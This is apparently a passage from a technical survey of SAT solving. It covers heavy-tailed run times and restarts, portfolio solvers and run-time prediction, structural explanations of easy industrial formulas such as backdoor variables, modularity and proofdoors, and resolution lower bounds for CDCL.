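Run times can differ enormously even when the same solver runs twice on the same formula. The comparison so far does not account for this, because it treats difficulty as a property of the formula. Cheeseman and colleagues noticed such variation near the peak for graph colouring, where random tie-breaking made run times vary widely on a single graph. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions away from the peak where random formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard.

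Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied this variation by running a solver up to 10,000 times on a single instance. They modified existing backtracking solvers, changing only how the next decision was chosen. The modified solvers picked at random among all options scoring within a set percentage of the highest, rather than always picking the highest. They remained complete, so every run would have finished eventually.

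One test problem was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. On an 11 by 11 square with 30% of the cells filled in, half the runs succeeded after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs succeeded within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not succeeded after a million.

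Such run times have a heavy tail. If T is the run time, a distribution is heavy-tailed in the sense Gomes and colleagues use when, for large t,

P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−α), with 0 < α < 2.

For an ordinary distribution such as the normal, this probability falls at least exponentially, so extremely long runs practically never happen. Here it falls only as a power of t. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and if α is at most 1, the mean is infinite too. The study's estimates of α ranged from 0.10 for a register allocation problem to 0.67 for a planning problem. With α = 0.1, making the time limit a thousand times longer only halves the share of unfinished runs.

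In this range, the measured average run time keeps rising as runs accumulate, because increasingly long runs appear. Suppose P(T > t) = t^(−1/2) for t above 1 second. The median run takes 4 seconds, but the longest of 100 runs will typically take around 10,000 seconds, and the longest of 10,000 runs around 100 million seconds.

The mean run time of a real search is finite, because a complete solver on n variables always stops. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that the power law describes run times over several orders of magnitude, up to a limit that is exponential in problem size and that experiments rarely reach.

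A simple model shows where a power law can come from. Suppose an early mistake traps the solver in a part of the search tree that contains no solution, and that this part has depth at least d with probability p^d. Deep traps are then exponentially rare. But searching a trap of depth d takes about 2^d steps, so the cost of a trap grows exponentially as well. Putting t = 2^d gives

P(T > t) ≈ p^(log2 t) = t^(−log2(1/p)).

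For p = 0.7, α is about 0.51. The exponent falls below 1 whenever p is greater than 1/2.

Gomes and colleagues explain the mistakes in terms of a few critical variables that largely fix all the others, which later work developed into the idea of backdoor variables. A run that sets these variables correctly at the start finishes quickly, but one that sets others first may try exponentially many combinations of values for variables that don't matter. Relsat, one of the solvers they tested, could learn clauses and jump back past irrelevant decisions, as CDCL solvers do. On the planning problem it had α = 0.67, against 0.36 for a solver without these techniques, so its run times were still heavy-tailed, but less so.

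They found heavy tails only on instances that have solutions. Run times varied much less on unsatisfiable instances, where every run has to rule out the whole search space.

### Restarts

If some runs are very short and others very long, it pays to give up early and try again. Suppose a solver finishes in 1 second with probability 0.1 and otherwise needs 10^6 seconds. Its mean run time is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 ≈ 900,000 seconds,

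or more than ten days. If the solver instead stops after each second and restarts with new random choices, every attempt costs 1 second and succeeds with probability 0.1. It needs ten attempts on average, so the mean is 10 seconds. The chance that it is still running after 100 seconds is 0.9^100, about 1 in 38,000.

In general, with a cut-off c, each attempt succeeds with probability p = P(T ≤ c), independently of the others. The chance that the first j attempts all fail is (1 − p)^j, which falls exponentially in j, so the total run time has no heavy tail even if T has one. The mean total time is the average length of an attempt, counting failed attempts as c, divided by p.

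The cut-off has to be about right. In the example, a cut-off below 1 second means that the solver never finishes, and a cut-off of 1,000 seconds raises the mean from 10 seconds to 9,001. Gomes and colleagues measured the effect on a planning problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane:

| Cut-off (backtracks) | Attempts that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
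| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cut-off, more than 99% of attempts fail, but the total is still about 165 times smaller than with the longest cut-off. The original solver, without randomness, took 108 minutes on this problem, and the version with restarts averaged 95 seconds. On a circuit design problem, the original had not finished after 24 hours, while the version with restarts averaged 165 seconds. On a blocks-world puzzle with no sign of a heavy tail, restarts cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of restarts, because the researchers chose the cut-offs by experimenting on the same problems and did not count that time.

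A user who faces a new formula doesn't know its run-time distribution. Luby and colleagues devised a schedule for this situation. It uses attempts of lengths

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

in some fixed unit. Whenever the solver has completed two attempts of the same length, it makes one of twice that length. Short attempts remain frequent, so the schedule exploits short runs if there are any, and the occasional long attempts cover cases in which every run is long. The mean time exceeds that of the best fixed cut-off by at most a logarithmic factor, and no schedule that ignores the distribution can guarantee a better rate of growth. In the example above, with a unit of 1 second, the schedule takes about 17 seconds on average, against 10 for the best cut-off. Gomes and colleagues found that it often converged too slowly in practice, and Toby Walsh proposed cut-offs that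 grow by a constant factor instead.

Wörz and Lorenz proved in 2021 that, under mild technical conditions, restarts help any algorithm whose run times are long-tailed, even if they don't follow a true power law. Long-tailed means roughly that a run that has already lasted very long will probably last much longer. But each attempt must have an independent chance of finishing quickly on the same formula. If the solver in the example were fast on 10% of formulas and slow on the rest, whatever its random choices, it would never solve the slow ones if it restarted every second.

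This limits what heavy tails can explain about verification, where the desired answer is usually "unsatisfiable". The large gains came on satisfiable instances, which in verification correspond to systems with bugs. On a safe system, an independent attempt can succeed only by completing a whole refutation. CDCL solvers keep learned clauses when they restart, so a proof can grow over many attempts. Those attempts are not independent, so the calculation above does not apply to them. Restarts can still help. According to Zulkoski and colleagues, one reason is that restarts let a solver combine clauses learned in different parts of the search tree.

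### Portfolios and run-time prediction

When one solver is slow on a formula however often it restarts, another may be fast. Xu and colleagues ran seven solvers on formulas from competitions held between 2002 and 2006, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. Of the formulas that at least one of the seven solved, four of the solvers solved these shares:

| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
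| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% |

A portfolio combines several solvers to exploit such differences. The simplest kind runs them all side by side. Seven solvers that share one processor equally take at most about seven times as long as the fastest would alone, which is a small slowdown if the others would have taken days. If the fastest solver could be predicted, running only that one would avoid the slowdown.

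SATzilla, the portfolio that Xu and colleagues built, makes this choice with empirical hardness models, which predict a particular solver's run time from measurable features of a formula. The 2007 version used 48 features. Some describe the formula's size, such as the numbers of variables and clauses and the ratio between them. Others describe how often variables occur, how many of their occurrences are negated, and how many clauses have at most one unnegated variable. The rest come from very short trial runs and include how many variables unit propagation sets and how quickly local search improves.

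To train a model, the researchers run the solver on many formulas and record its times. They then fit weights w1, ..., wd so that

log(run time) ≈ w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wd·fd

holds as closely as possible on the training formulas, where each f is a feature or a product of two features. The fit uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a small penalty on large weights. It uses logarithms because run times range from milliseconds to weeks, and without them the longest runs would dominate the fit.

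A run stopped at a time limit of 1,200 seconds might have needed 1,300 seconds or a million. Dropping such runs, or counting them as 1,200 seconds, makes the predicted run times too short. Xu and colleagues instead fit a first model, use it to estimate how long each stopped run would have taken given that it exceeded the limit, and refit the model with these estimates. They repeat the last two steps until the model stops changing.

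Predictions are more accurate when they take into account whether the formula is satisfiable, but that is what the solver has to find out. SATzilla therefore uses a classifier to estimate, from the same features, the probability that the formula is satisfiable. It uses this probability to weight the predictions of two models, one trained on satisfiable formulas and one on unsatisfiable formulas. The classifier was right for 94% of random formulas, 92% of industrial ones and 70% of handmade ones. Of the handmade formulas it labelled satisfiable, 40% were unsatisfiable. Such a classifier would be useless as a verifier, but in a portfolio a wrong guess only wastes time, because an ordinary solver still produces the answer.

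On a new industrial formula, SATzilla first runs one solver for 2 seconds, which solved 32% of the industrial set. It then computes features for up to 60 seconds, predicts the run time of each of its four main solvers, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If computing the features takes too long, it runs Eureka instead.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition, where more than 30 solvers took part. On a mix of all categories of test formulas from earlier competitions, it averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for its best single component. On random formulas alone, it was more than three times as fast as its best component. The gain in average time was smaller on industrial formulas, about 23%, partly because computing the features took longer and timed out on 15.5% of the test formulas.

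*Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) replaced this machinery with a nearest-neighbour method and reported better efficiency than SATzilla's. Given a new formula, the method finds the training formulas with the most similar features and chooses a solver based on how the solvers performed on them.

### Unfamiliar formulas

Both approaches rely on the assumption that new formulas resemble the training formulas. Xu and colleagues state this assumption in the first step of their recipe, choosing a target distribution of instances. For their main tests, they split one collection at random into training and test formulas, so a test formula often had close relatives in the training set. They also simulated the industrial category of the 2007 competition with a version of SATzilla trained only on earlier years. It solved 87% of the formulas, compared with 82% for the best of that year's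 medal winners in the category. This is evidence that the models carry over from one year's competition to the next, but weaker evidence that they would carry over to a new kind of circuit or a new way of encoding programs.

The contrast that Zulkoski and colleagues found suggests that a model based on size and density would look excellent if it were trained and tested on SAGE formulas, but could fail badly on formulas from elsewhere. SATzilla's features are much richer, but a few clauses can still change a formula's difficulty without noticeably changing its statistics. For example, a formula with 100,000 clauses might be too hard for any solver to settle. Adding the eight clauses that rule out all eight combinations of values for three of its variables gives it a refutation of seven resolution steps but barely changes its average features. The short trial runs might reveal the contradiction,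 but only if they happen to decide those variables.

A more basic gap is that the reported speed-ups don't measure how well the models would recognise a formula on which every solver fails. Xu and colleagues removed from their data every formula that none of the seven solvers finished in 1,200 seconds, which was about 32% of the collection. This made sense for choosing between solvers, since none of the seven would have settled those formulas within the limit.

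## Structure in industrial formulas

A model such as SATzilla's can predict that a formula will be easy without explaining why. Explaining CDCL's success requires a property that industrial formulas share and that can be used to prove the solver finishes quickly. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021), using terms from the computer scientist Stefan Szeider, calls a property correlative if industrial formulas typically have it and it correlates with run time, and rigorous if it supports a theorem about difficulty. Researchers have proposed many properties over the past 25 years, but none has been both correlative and rigorous for a large share of industrial formulas.

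Most proposals start from the variable incidence graph, which has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same clause. The graph ignores negation, so a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one can have the same graph.

### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. To compute it, one groups the variables into overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. The variables of each clause must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing a given variable must be connected in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

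Small treewidth guarantees that a formula can be solved quickly. An algorithm can work from the leaves of the tree to the root, listing every assignment to the variables in each bag. It keeps those that satisfy the clauses inside the bag and agree with some surviving assignment in each bag directly below. The formula is satisfiable exactly when an assignment survives at the root. With width w, each bag has at most 2^(w+1) assignments, so the running time is about 2^w times a polynomial. For example, the chain (x1 or x2), (not x2 or x3), (not x3 or x4) and so on has treewidth 1, so the algorithm can easily handle a million such clauses.

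Industrial formulas are usually much wider. Zulkoski and colleagues computed upper bounds on the treewidth of 1,181 formulas from the application tracks of SAT competitions, which averaged 32% of the number of variables. At that average, 2^w would be about 10^963 for a formula with 10,000 variables. The true widths may be smaller, but other researchers have found easy industrial formulas whose treewidth is certainly large. CDCL also doesn't work through bags. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) points out that even a small treewidth would explain CDCL's speed only if CDCL somehow benefited from it.

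### Backdoors and backbones

Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced backdoor variables in 2003. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if a fast method such as unit propagation can decide the rest of the formula whatever values those variables take. A solver given a strong backdoor of b variables needs to try at most 2^b assignments to them. A set is a weak backdoor if at least one assignment to its variables lets the fast method find a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have weak backdoors.

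A backdoor can be a small part of a formula and still be too large to search exhaustively. The inputs of a circuit form a strong backdoor, because unit propagation sets every gate once every input has a value. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has thousands of gates but only 64 inputs, and those inputs can take 2^64 combinations of values, about 1.8 × 10^19, which is far too many to try.

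Researchers have found weak backdoors containing around 1% of the variables in many satisfiable industrial formulas. But verification mostly needs proofs of unsatisfiability, and Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute any useful bound on the size of strong backdoors. They instead measured a variant that accounts for clause learning and restarts, defined as a set of variables that lets CDCL settle the formula by making decisions on those variables alone. They proved that allowing restarts can shrink such a set from a fixed fraction of N variables to about log N, at least for a simplified solver that never backjumps.

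To find such a set for an unsatisfiable formula, they ran a solver to completion and collected the variables in the learned clauses that its refutation used. This method requires solving the formula first and gives only an upper bound, which averaged 35% of the variables on application formulas. That is again too large for a useful guarantee.

The measure does track the effect of restarts. On 2,145 formulas from the test generator SAGE, a solver used 13% of the variables and took 6.1 seconds on average when it restarted after every conflict. It used 16% and took 8.6 seconds with the Luby schedule, and used 25% and took 18.1 seconds without restarts.

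The backbone of a satisfiable formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. In the six-clause example used earlier to explain CDCL, a is false in every solution, so a belongs to the backbone. If a solver were given the backbone and its values, it could fix those variables without losing any solutions. But a large backbone doesn't make a formula easy. Suppose a formula encodes the search for an encryption key, and only one key fits the intercepted data. Every variable can then be in the backbone, and finding the key may still be infeasible.

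### Communities

A formula might also be easy because it consists of nearly separate parts. Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016), in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, looked for such parts with a method from the study of social and other networks. It divides the nodes of a graph into communities and scores the division by its modularity:

Q = sum over communities of [(share of edges inside) − (share of edge ends)²]

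The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the community if the ends of all edges were joined at random. A single community containing everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. Ten equal communities with 90% of the edges inside them score 0.9 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.8. The modularity of a graph is the highest score that any division into communities achieves. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers use fast methods that give a lower bound on the modularity.

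Ansótegui and colleagues found high modularity in most industrial formulas and very low modularity in random ones. They also found that learned clauses usually contain variables from different communities, so the solver gradually destroys the original community structure. CDCL therefore doesn't simply solve the communities one by one.

### How well these measures predict run time

Zulkoski and colleagues, whose model based on size and density did poorly on application formulas, also tested all of these measures. They added 753 handmade and 126 random formulas to the application and SAGE formulas. Each model in the table uses the number of variables, the number of clauses and one structural measure to predict the run time of MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track in 2016. The first four measures are given as fractions of the number of variables.

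| Measure | Mean, application | Mean, random | R², application | R², SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth (upper bound) | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Backdoor with learning and restarts | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Backbone | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Modularity | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Application formulas differ clearly from random ones on most of these measures, but no measure explains as much as a fifth of the variation in run time among application formulas. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some measures require so much computation that the researchers obtained them for only a few hundred formulas. The high values for SAGE add little, because size and density alone gave 0.84.

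Combining measures improved the fit. The best five-measure model, which included modularity, density and backdoor size, reached an R² of 0.29 on application formulas. Even this figure is somewhat inflated, because it is the best result from trying every combination of five measures.

An earlier study found a much stronger link between communities and run time. It pooled industrial, handmade and random formulas, whereas Zulkoski and colleagues analysed them separately. In a pooled set, a model can score well just by distinguishing industrial formulas from random ones.

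### Hard formulas with good communities

Mull and colleagues proved that SAT remains NP-hard even when every formula has excellent community structure. Their proof turns any formula F into one with high modularity:

1. Add a new variable x and, for every pair of variables y and z in F, the clause (x or y or z). Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the enlarged formula is satisfiable exactly when F is. Every two variables now share a clause, so the graph has every possible edge.
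2. Make c copies of the enlarged formula, each with its own variables, and join them with "and". The result is satisfiable exactly when F is.

Any SAT formula F can be turned into one with high modularity by making c separate copies of it and adding clauses that connect every pair of variables within each copy without affecting satisfiability. Each copy then has every possible edge inside it and none leaving it. Since a copy contains 1/c of the edges, the modularity is at least c × (1/c − 1/c²) = 1 − 1/c, or 0.99 for a hundred copies. If F has 1,000 variables, a hundred copies need about 50 million added clauses, which is a large number but grows only polynomially with the size of F. A fast algorithm for all formulas with modularity of at least 0.99 would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. The same argument works for any measure of community structure that gives a high score to a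 moderate number of separate, fully connected groups.

Engineers would not produce such formulas, so Mull and colleagues also studied a random model that others had designed to imitate industrial formulas. It divides n variables into c equal communities. With probability p, a clause takes all its variables from one community; otherwise, it takes each variable from a different one. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c. They proved that if c grows more slowly than n^(1/10) and the number of clauses is proportional to n, almost all unsatisfiable formulas from this model require exponentially long resolution refutations, so CDCL takes exponential time on them.

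This result doesn't extend to very small communities. If each has only about log n variables, some community will almost certainly be contradictory by itself and will have a short refutation. In experiments with the solver MiniSat, the size of the communities affected solving time far more than the size of the formula. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000.

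Communities could also make a formula practical to solve without making the number of steps polynomial. Mull and colleagues mention a possible reduction from 2^(n^(1/2)) steps to 2^(n^(1/4)). At n = 10,000, that would reduce 2^100 steps to about a thousand.

### Hierarchies and merges

Li and colleagues tried to exclude these counterexamples by dividing the graph into communities to maximise modularity, then dividing each community in the same way until no division improves the score. In a good hierarchy, the final communities are small, each community has few immediate parts, and few edges run between the parts. People tend to design large systems as modules within modules, so the formulas that describe these systems may have the same structure.

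Their collection had 10,869 formulas in five categories: verification, SAGE, cryptographic, handmade and random. A classifier used 49 measures, mostly of the hierarchy, to identify a formula's category with 99.6% accuracy. A second model predicted the logarithm of run time with an R² of about 0.83. When they fitted it to one category at a time, R² was 0.94 for SAGE, 0.74 for verification and 0.48 for cryptographic formulas.

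These results are much better than those of Zulkoski and colleagues, but the comparison is not fair. Li and colleagues used many more measures and a more flexible kind of model. Like the SATzilla researchers, they also removed the formulas that had timed out, along with those the solver had finished almost immediately, which left 1,880 formulas.

Researchers tested cause and effect by generating artificial formulas and varying one feature at a time. Increasing the size of the communities at the bottom of the hierarchy from 15 variables to 20 raised the run time from 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a four-level hierarchy raised the run time from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000, although an extra level also makes the formula several times larger.

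Li and colleagues proved that if a formula's community hierarchy is shallow and has few enough edges between communities, the formula's graph contains no large expander. An expander is a graph in which every set of up to half the nodes has many edges leaving it. Known proofs that a formula has no short resolution refutation rely on expansion, so they are harder to apply to formulas with such a hierarchy. Li and colleagues could not prove that a good hierarchy guarantees a short refutation.

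They also found hard formulas that pass most of the tests. One construction attaches a separate, tightly connected group of about log n new variables to each variable of a hard random formula. Nearly all the edges then lie inside small groups, so modularity is close to 1, but the random formula is as hard to refute as before. Limiting the edges between communities excludes this example. More contrived formulas also satisfy that limit but have no polynomial-size refutation.

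Mergeability was one of the best predictors in their run-time model. When two clauses share literals, resolution derives a shorter clause from them. Resolving (x or y or z) with (not x or y or z) gives (y or z), while resolving (x or y or z) with (not x or u or v) gives (y or z or u or v). Mergeability measures roughly how often clauses in a formula overlap in this way. An earlier experiment had shown that changing mergeability significantly affects run time, but Singh and colleagues consider it unclear whether industrial formulas consistently have high mergeability. No theorem guarantees that a formula with high mergeability is easy to solve.

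### Proofdoors

Singh and colleagues base their explanation on the refutation rather than the graph. They suggest that CDCL may do well on circuits because it can work through the formula in pieces and carry only a short summary from one piece to the next.

The summaries are interpolants. If a contradictory formula is split into parts A and B, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. A proofdoor divides the whole formula into chunks A1, ..., Ak and links them with interpolants I1, ..., I(k−1). Each interpolant follows from the previous one together with the current chunk and contradicts the remaining chunks.

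Checking that x + y equals y + x is a simple example. Suppose two circuits add the numbers bit by bit, as in addition by hand, and let chunk i contain the parts of both circuits that handle bit i. The formula also includes a clause requiring some output bit to differ. If the incoming carries agree, the two outputs at bit i agree, and so do the outgoing carries. The interpolant after chunk i therefore needs only three clauses, two requiring the carries to be equal and one requiring some later output bit to differ. After the last chunk there are no later bits, so the third clause is empty, which is a contradiction.

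The main theorem bounds the size of a resolution refutation by

O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c),

where

- n is the number of variables in the formula
- k is the number of chunks
- c is the largest number of clauses in any interpolant
- s is the largest number of clauses from one interpolant that are needed, along with the next chunk, to derive any single clause of the next interpolant; the last interpolant must also have at most s clauses
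- w is the largest pathwidth of any chunk, where pathwidth is like treewidth except that the bags form a line and the graph has nodes for clauses as well as variables

The bound comes from deriving each clause C of an interpolant separately. When all of C's literals are set to false, the current chunk is inconsistent with some set of at most s clauses from the previous interpolant. Adding those clauses to every bag of the chunk's path decomposition raises the pathwidth from w to at most w + s, and a contradictory formula of that pathwidth has a refutation of size O(n · 3^(w+s)). Undoing the assignment turns this refutation into a derivation of C. The remaining factors in the bound arise because there are k chunks and each interpolant has at most c clauses.

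Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor small if c and k grow at most linearly with n, and w and s grow at most logarithmically. The refutation then has polynomial size. For example, if w + s = log₂ n, then 3^(w+s) is about n^1.58 and the whole bound is about n^4.58.

The bit-by-bit adder's treewidth is small enough to give a guarantee by itself. Floating-point addition has large pathwidth, but Singh and colleagues proved that the formula for checking that a + b = b + a has a small proofdoor. The circuit compares the exponents, shifts the digits of the smaller number to line them up, adds, and rounds. The interpolants equate corresponding wires in the two copies, except for the comparison wires, where "greater" in one copy matches "less" in the other. With m exponent bits and p digit bits, c and k are O(m + p), while w and s are constants. The proof covers a simplified circuit that handles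 only ordinary positive numbers. These interpolants consist mostly of equalities like those that SAT sweeping looks for, which may partly explain why equivalence checking works well on similar circuits.

Integer multiplication also fits the scheme. Beame and Liew found short resolution refutations of formulas for identities such as xy = yx, although researchers had conjectured that none existed. For xy = yx, they take the first output bit where the two products differ and derive a contradiction from about log n neighbouring columns of the multiplication. The corresponding interpolants state that the most recent output bits agree and that a later bit differs.

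### Bad cuts and ideal solvers

The length of the proof depends on how the formula is divided into chunks. The short proof of xy = yx works through both multipliers together, because finishing one before starting the other would require too many clauses. Suppose that part B contains one multiplier, with output v, and part A contains everything else. Part A implies that v is not the correct product, so the interpolant must state "v ≠ x · y" as an "and" of clauses. When y = 1, this becomes "v ≠ x", which needs a separate clause to exclude each of the 2^n cases in which v and x are the same n-bit number. A clause that left out one of the bits would also exclude a case in which v and x differ. For 32-bit numbers, that is more than four billion clauses.

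A solver is not given the division of a formula into chunks. Even with that division, deciding whether the formula has a proofdoor with stated values of c, w, s and k is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues prove that an idealised CDCL solver can refute any formula with a small proofdoor in polynomial time. This solver makes the best possible choice at every decision, restarts after every conflict and never deletes a learned clause. A real solver chooses variables by activity scores and discards most of its learned clauses. The theorem therefore establishes that a short run exists, but not that any real solver will find it. Finding a short resolution refutation is NP-hard in general, even when one exists.

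Singh and colleagues also prove that no parameter can give a complete test for easy formulas. Their proof uses a generator that produces a formula for each number t by simulating another program M for t steps. If M has not halted, the generator outputs an immediate contradiction. If M has halted, it outputs a formula stating that t + 1 pigeons fit into t holes with one pigeon per hole, whose resolution refutations are all exponentially long. The generated formulas therefore all have short refutations exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. The result concerns arbitrary generators, so some parameter might still cover most of the formulas that come from real circuits.

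Nobody has yet found a parameter that is both typical of industrial formulas and sufficient for a guarantee. High modularity is typical, but some highly modular formulas are provably hard. Small treewidth and small strong backdoors are sufficient, but many easy industrial formulas have large treewidth, and nobody can measure strong backdoors at industrial scale. Small proofdoors guarantee short refutations, and certain arithmetic circuits provably have them, but Singh and colleagues did not measure how common they are in industrial formulas. There may be no single explanation. Mull and colleagues think it probable that different families of industrial formulas are easy for different reasons. If so, solvers' success on circuits would be weak evidence about formulas from a new source, such as trained neural networks.

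## Proof-size lower bounds on what solvers can do

Certain formulas have been proved hard for every CDCL solver without assuming P ≠ NP, though nobody can yet prove that industrial formulas as a class are easy. The hardness proofs set a lower bound on the length of refutations, so any solver that produces such refutations must be slow.

Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011), proved that a CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula with n variables yields a resolution refutation at most n times as long as the run. This holds whatever rules the solver uses for decisions, learning and restarts. So if the shortest resolution refutation of a formula with 10,000 variables has 2^100 steps, every CDCL run on it takes at least about 10^26 steps.

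DPLL, which does not learn clauses, produces a more restricted proof. Its search tree, turned upside down, is a tree-like refutation, in which each derived clause can be used in only one later step, so a clause needed in two steps must be derived twice.

### Pigeons and holes

The best-known hard formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two pigeons in the same hole. Take three pigeons a, b and c and two holes, and let a1 mean that pigeon a is in hole 1. There are nine clauses:

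- every pigeon has a hole: (a1 or a2), (b1 or b2), (c1 or c2)
- no two share hole 1: (not a1 or not b1), (not a1 or not c1), (not b1 or not c1)
- no two share hole 2: (not a2 or not b2), (not a2 or not c2), (not b2 or not c2)

Ten resolution steps refute them:

1. Resolving (a1 or a2) with (not a1 or not b1) gives (a2 or not b1), and resolving that with (b1 or b2) gives (a2 or b2). One of a and b is therefore in hole 2.
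2. The same two steps with the holes swapped give (a1 or b1).
3. Resolving (a1 or b1) with (not a1 or not c1) and then with (not b1 or not c1) gives (not c1).
4. The same two steps with the holes swapped give (not c2).
5. Resolving (c1 or c2) with (not c1) and then with (not c2) gives the empty clause.

This method works for any number of holes. For every set S of holes, it derives a clause stating that at least one of the first |S| + 1 pigeons is in a hole outside S. When S contains all the holes, the clause is empty. But n holes have 2^n sets, which is about a thousand for 10 holes and 10^30 for 100. A person would count, so only the size of S would matter, but a clause cannot express a size, so this refutation treats every set separately.

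Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formula grow exponentially with the number of holes, n. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) states the theorem as the existence of a constant c > 1 such that the formula has no resolution refutation of size c^n. With 100 holes, the formula has only 10,100 variables and about 505,000 clauses, an ordinary size for an industrial formula.

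### Refutations that need wide clauses

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later found a more general method, which simplified essentially all the earlier lower bounds for resolution, according to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023). It uses the width of a refutation, which is the number of literals in its largest clause. *On the Complexity of Finding Narrow Proofs* (2012) states that if a formula with n variables and at most three literals per clause has a refutation of length S, it also has one of width O(√(n log S)).

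To see why, call a clause wide if it has more than d literals. There are only 2n literals, so some literal occurs in at least a fraction d/2n of the wide clauses. Setting it to true satisfies those clauses and removes them, which leaves a refutation of a simpler formula. After about (2n/d) ln S rounds, no wide clauses remain. Undoing the assignments adds about one literal to the width per round, so the total width is roughly

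d + (2n/d) ln S.

Choosing d = √(2n ln S) minimizes this and gives the bound. The narrow refutation may be much longer than the original.

The relation is most useful in its contrapositive form. If every refutation has width at least W, then every refutation has length at least 2^(Ω(W²/n)). A minimum width proportional to n therefore implies exponential length, while a minimum width of about √n gives only a constant lower bound.

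Tseitin formulas show how to prove that the width is large. Take a graph with a variable for every edge and a label, 0 or 1, for every vertex. The formula requires the exclusive-or of the edges at each vertex to equal its label. On a triangle with edges x, y and z, for example, the equations could be

x ⊕ y = 1, y ⊕ z = 0, x ⊕ z = 0.

Every variable occurs twice, so adding the equations gives 0 = 1. The same happens on any graph whose labels have an odd sum.

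Now let the graph be an expander with N vertices and a fixed number of edges at each vertex. Define the score of a clause in the refutation as the smallest number of vertices whose equations imply it. Each original clause has score 1, and the empty clause has score N because removing any one vertex's equation makes the rest satisfiable. A resolvent's score is at most the sum of its parents' scores, so some clause C has a score between N/3 and 2N/3. Let V be a smallest set of vertices whose equations imply C.

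Every edge that leaves V must appear in C. Suppose one such edge, attached to the vertex v in V, did not. Since V is as small as possible, some assignment makes C false and satisfies the equation of every vertex in V except v. Flipping the edge's value satisfies v's equation without affecting C or any other equation in V. All the equations in V would then hold while C was false, which is impossible. An expander has many edges leaving V, so the width of C is proportional to N. The number of variables is also proportional to N, so the refutation has exponential length.

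A similar argument explains why unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas of fixed density almost never have short refutations. The formula's clauses take the place of the vertices. Any sufficiently small set of clauses is almost certainly satisfiable and, unless it is tiny, contains many variables that occur in only one of its clauses. Those variables must appear in C for the same reason as the edges that leave V.

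### How closely CDCL matches resolution

A lower bound on refutation size limits CDCL, but a short refutation helps only if the solver can find it. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved that CDCL with restarts can match resolution if its decisions are perfect. If a refutation with M steps exists, some sequence of decisions and restarts lets the solver finish after learning O(n³M) clauses. Beame and Sun (2026), in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations*, give a simple proof of an O(n²M) bound, which matches the best earlier one. These results assume that the solver completes unit propagation before each decision and never deletes a learned clause.

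The solver only has to absorb the clauses of the refutation, not learn them. It has absorbed a clause when unit propagation already reaches every conclusion that the clause would add. For example, (x or not z) and (y or z) absorb (x or y). If x is false, z must be false, so y must be true. If y is false, z must be true, so x must be true.

When a clause in the refutation is not yet absorbed, the right decisions set its literals to false one by one until there is a conflict. The clause learned from the conflict lets propagation go further after the next restart. Repeating this enough times absorbs every clause in the refutation, and propagation alone then reaches a contradiction.

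Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2014), in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*, replaced perfect decisions with random ones. If a formula has a refutation of width k, their solver proves it unsatisfiable with probability at least 1/2 within

O(k² ln(kn) · n^(2k+1))

conflicts. It must restart often, make completely random decisions often, and keep all learned clauses. The bound is polynomial for fixed k but enormous in practice. For 1,000 variables and width 3, the factor n^(2k+1) is already 10^21.

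Formulas of bounded treewidth have narrow refutations, so this version of CDCL solves them in polynomial time. This partly answers Mull and colleagues' objection to treewidth as an explanation. But the treewidth appears in the exponent of n, so the guarantee is much weaker than the one for an algorithm that works through the bags of a tree decomposition.

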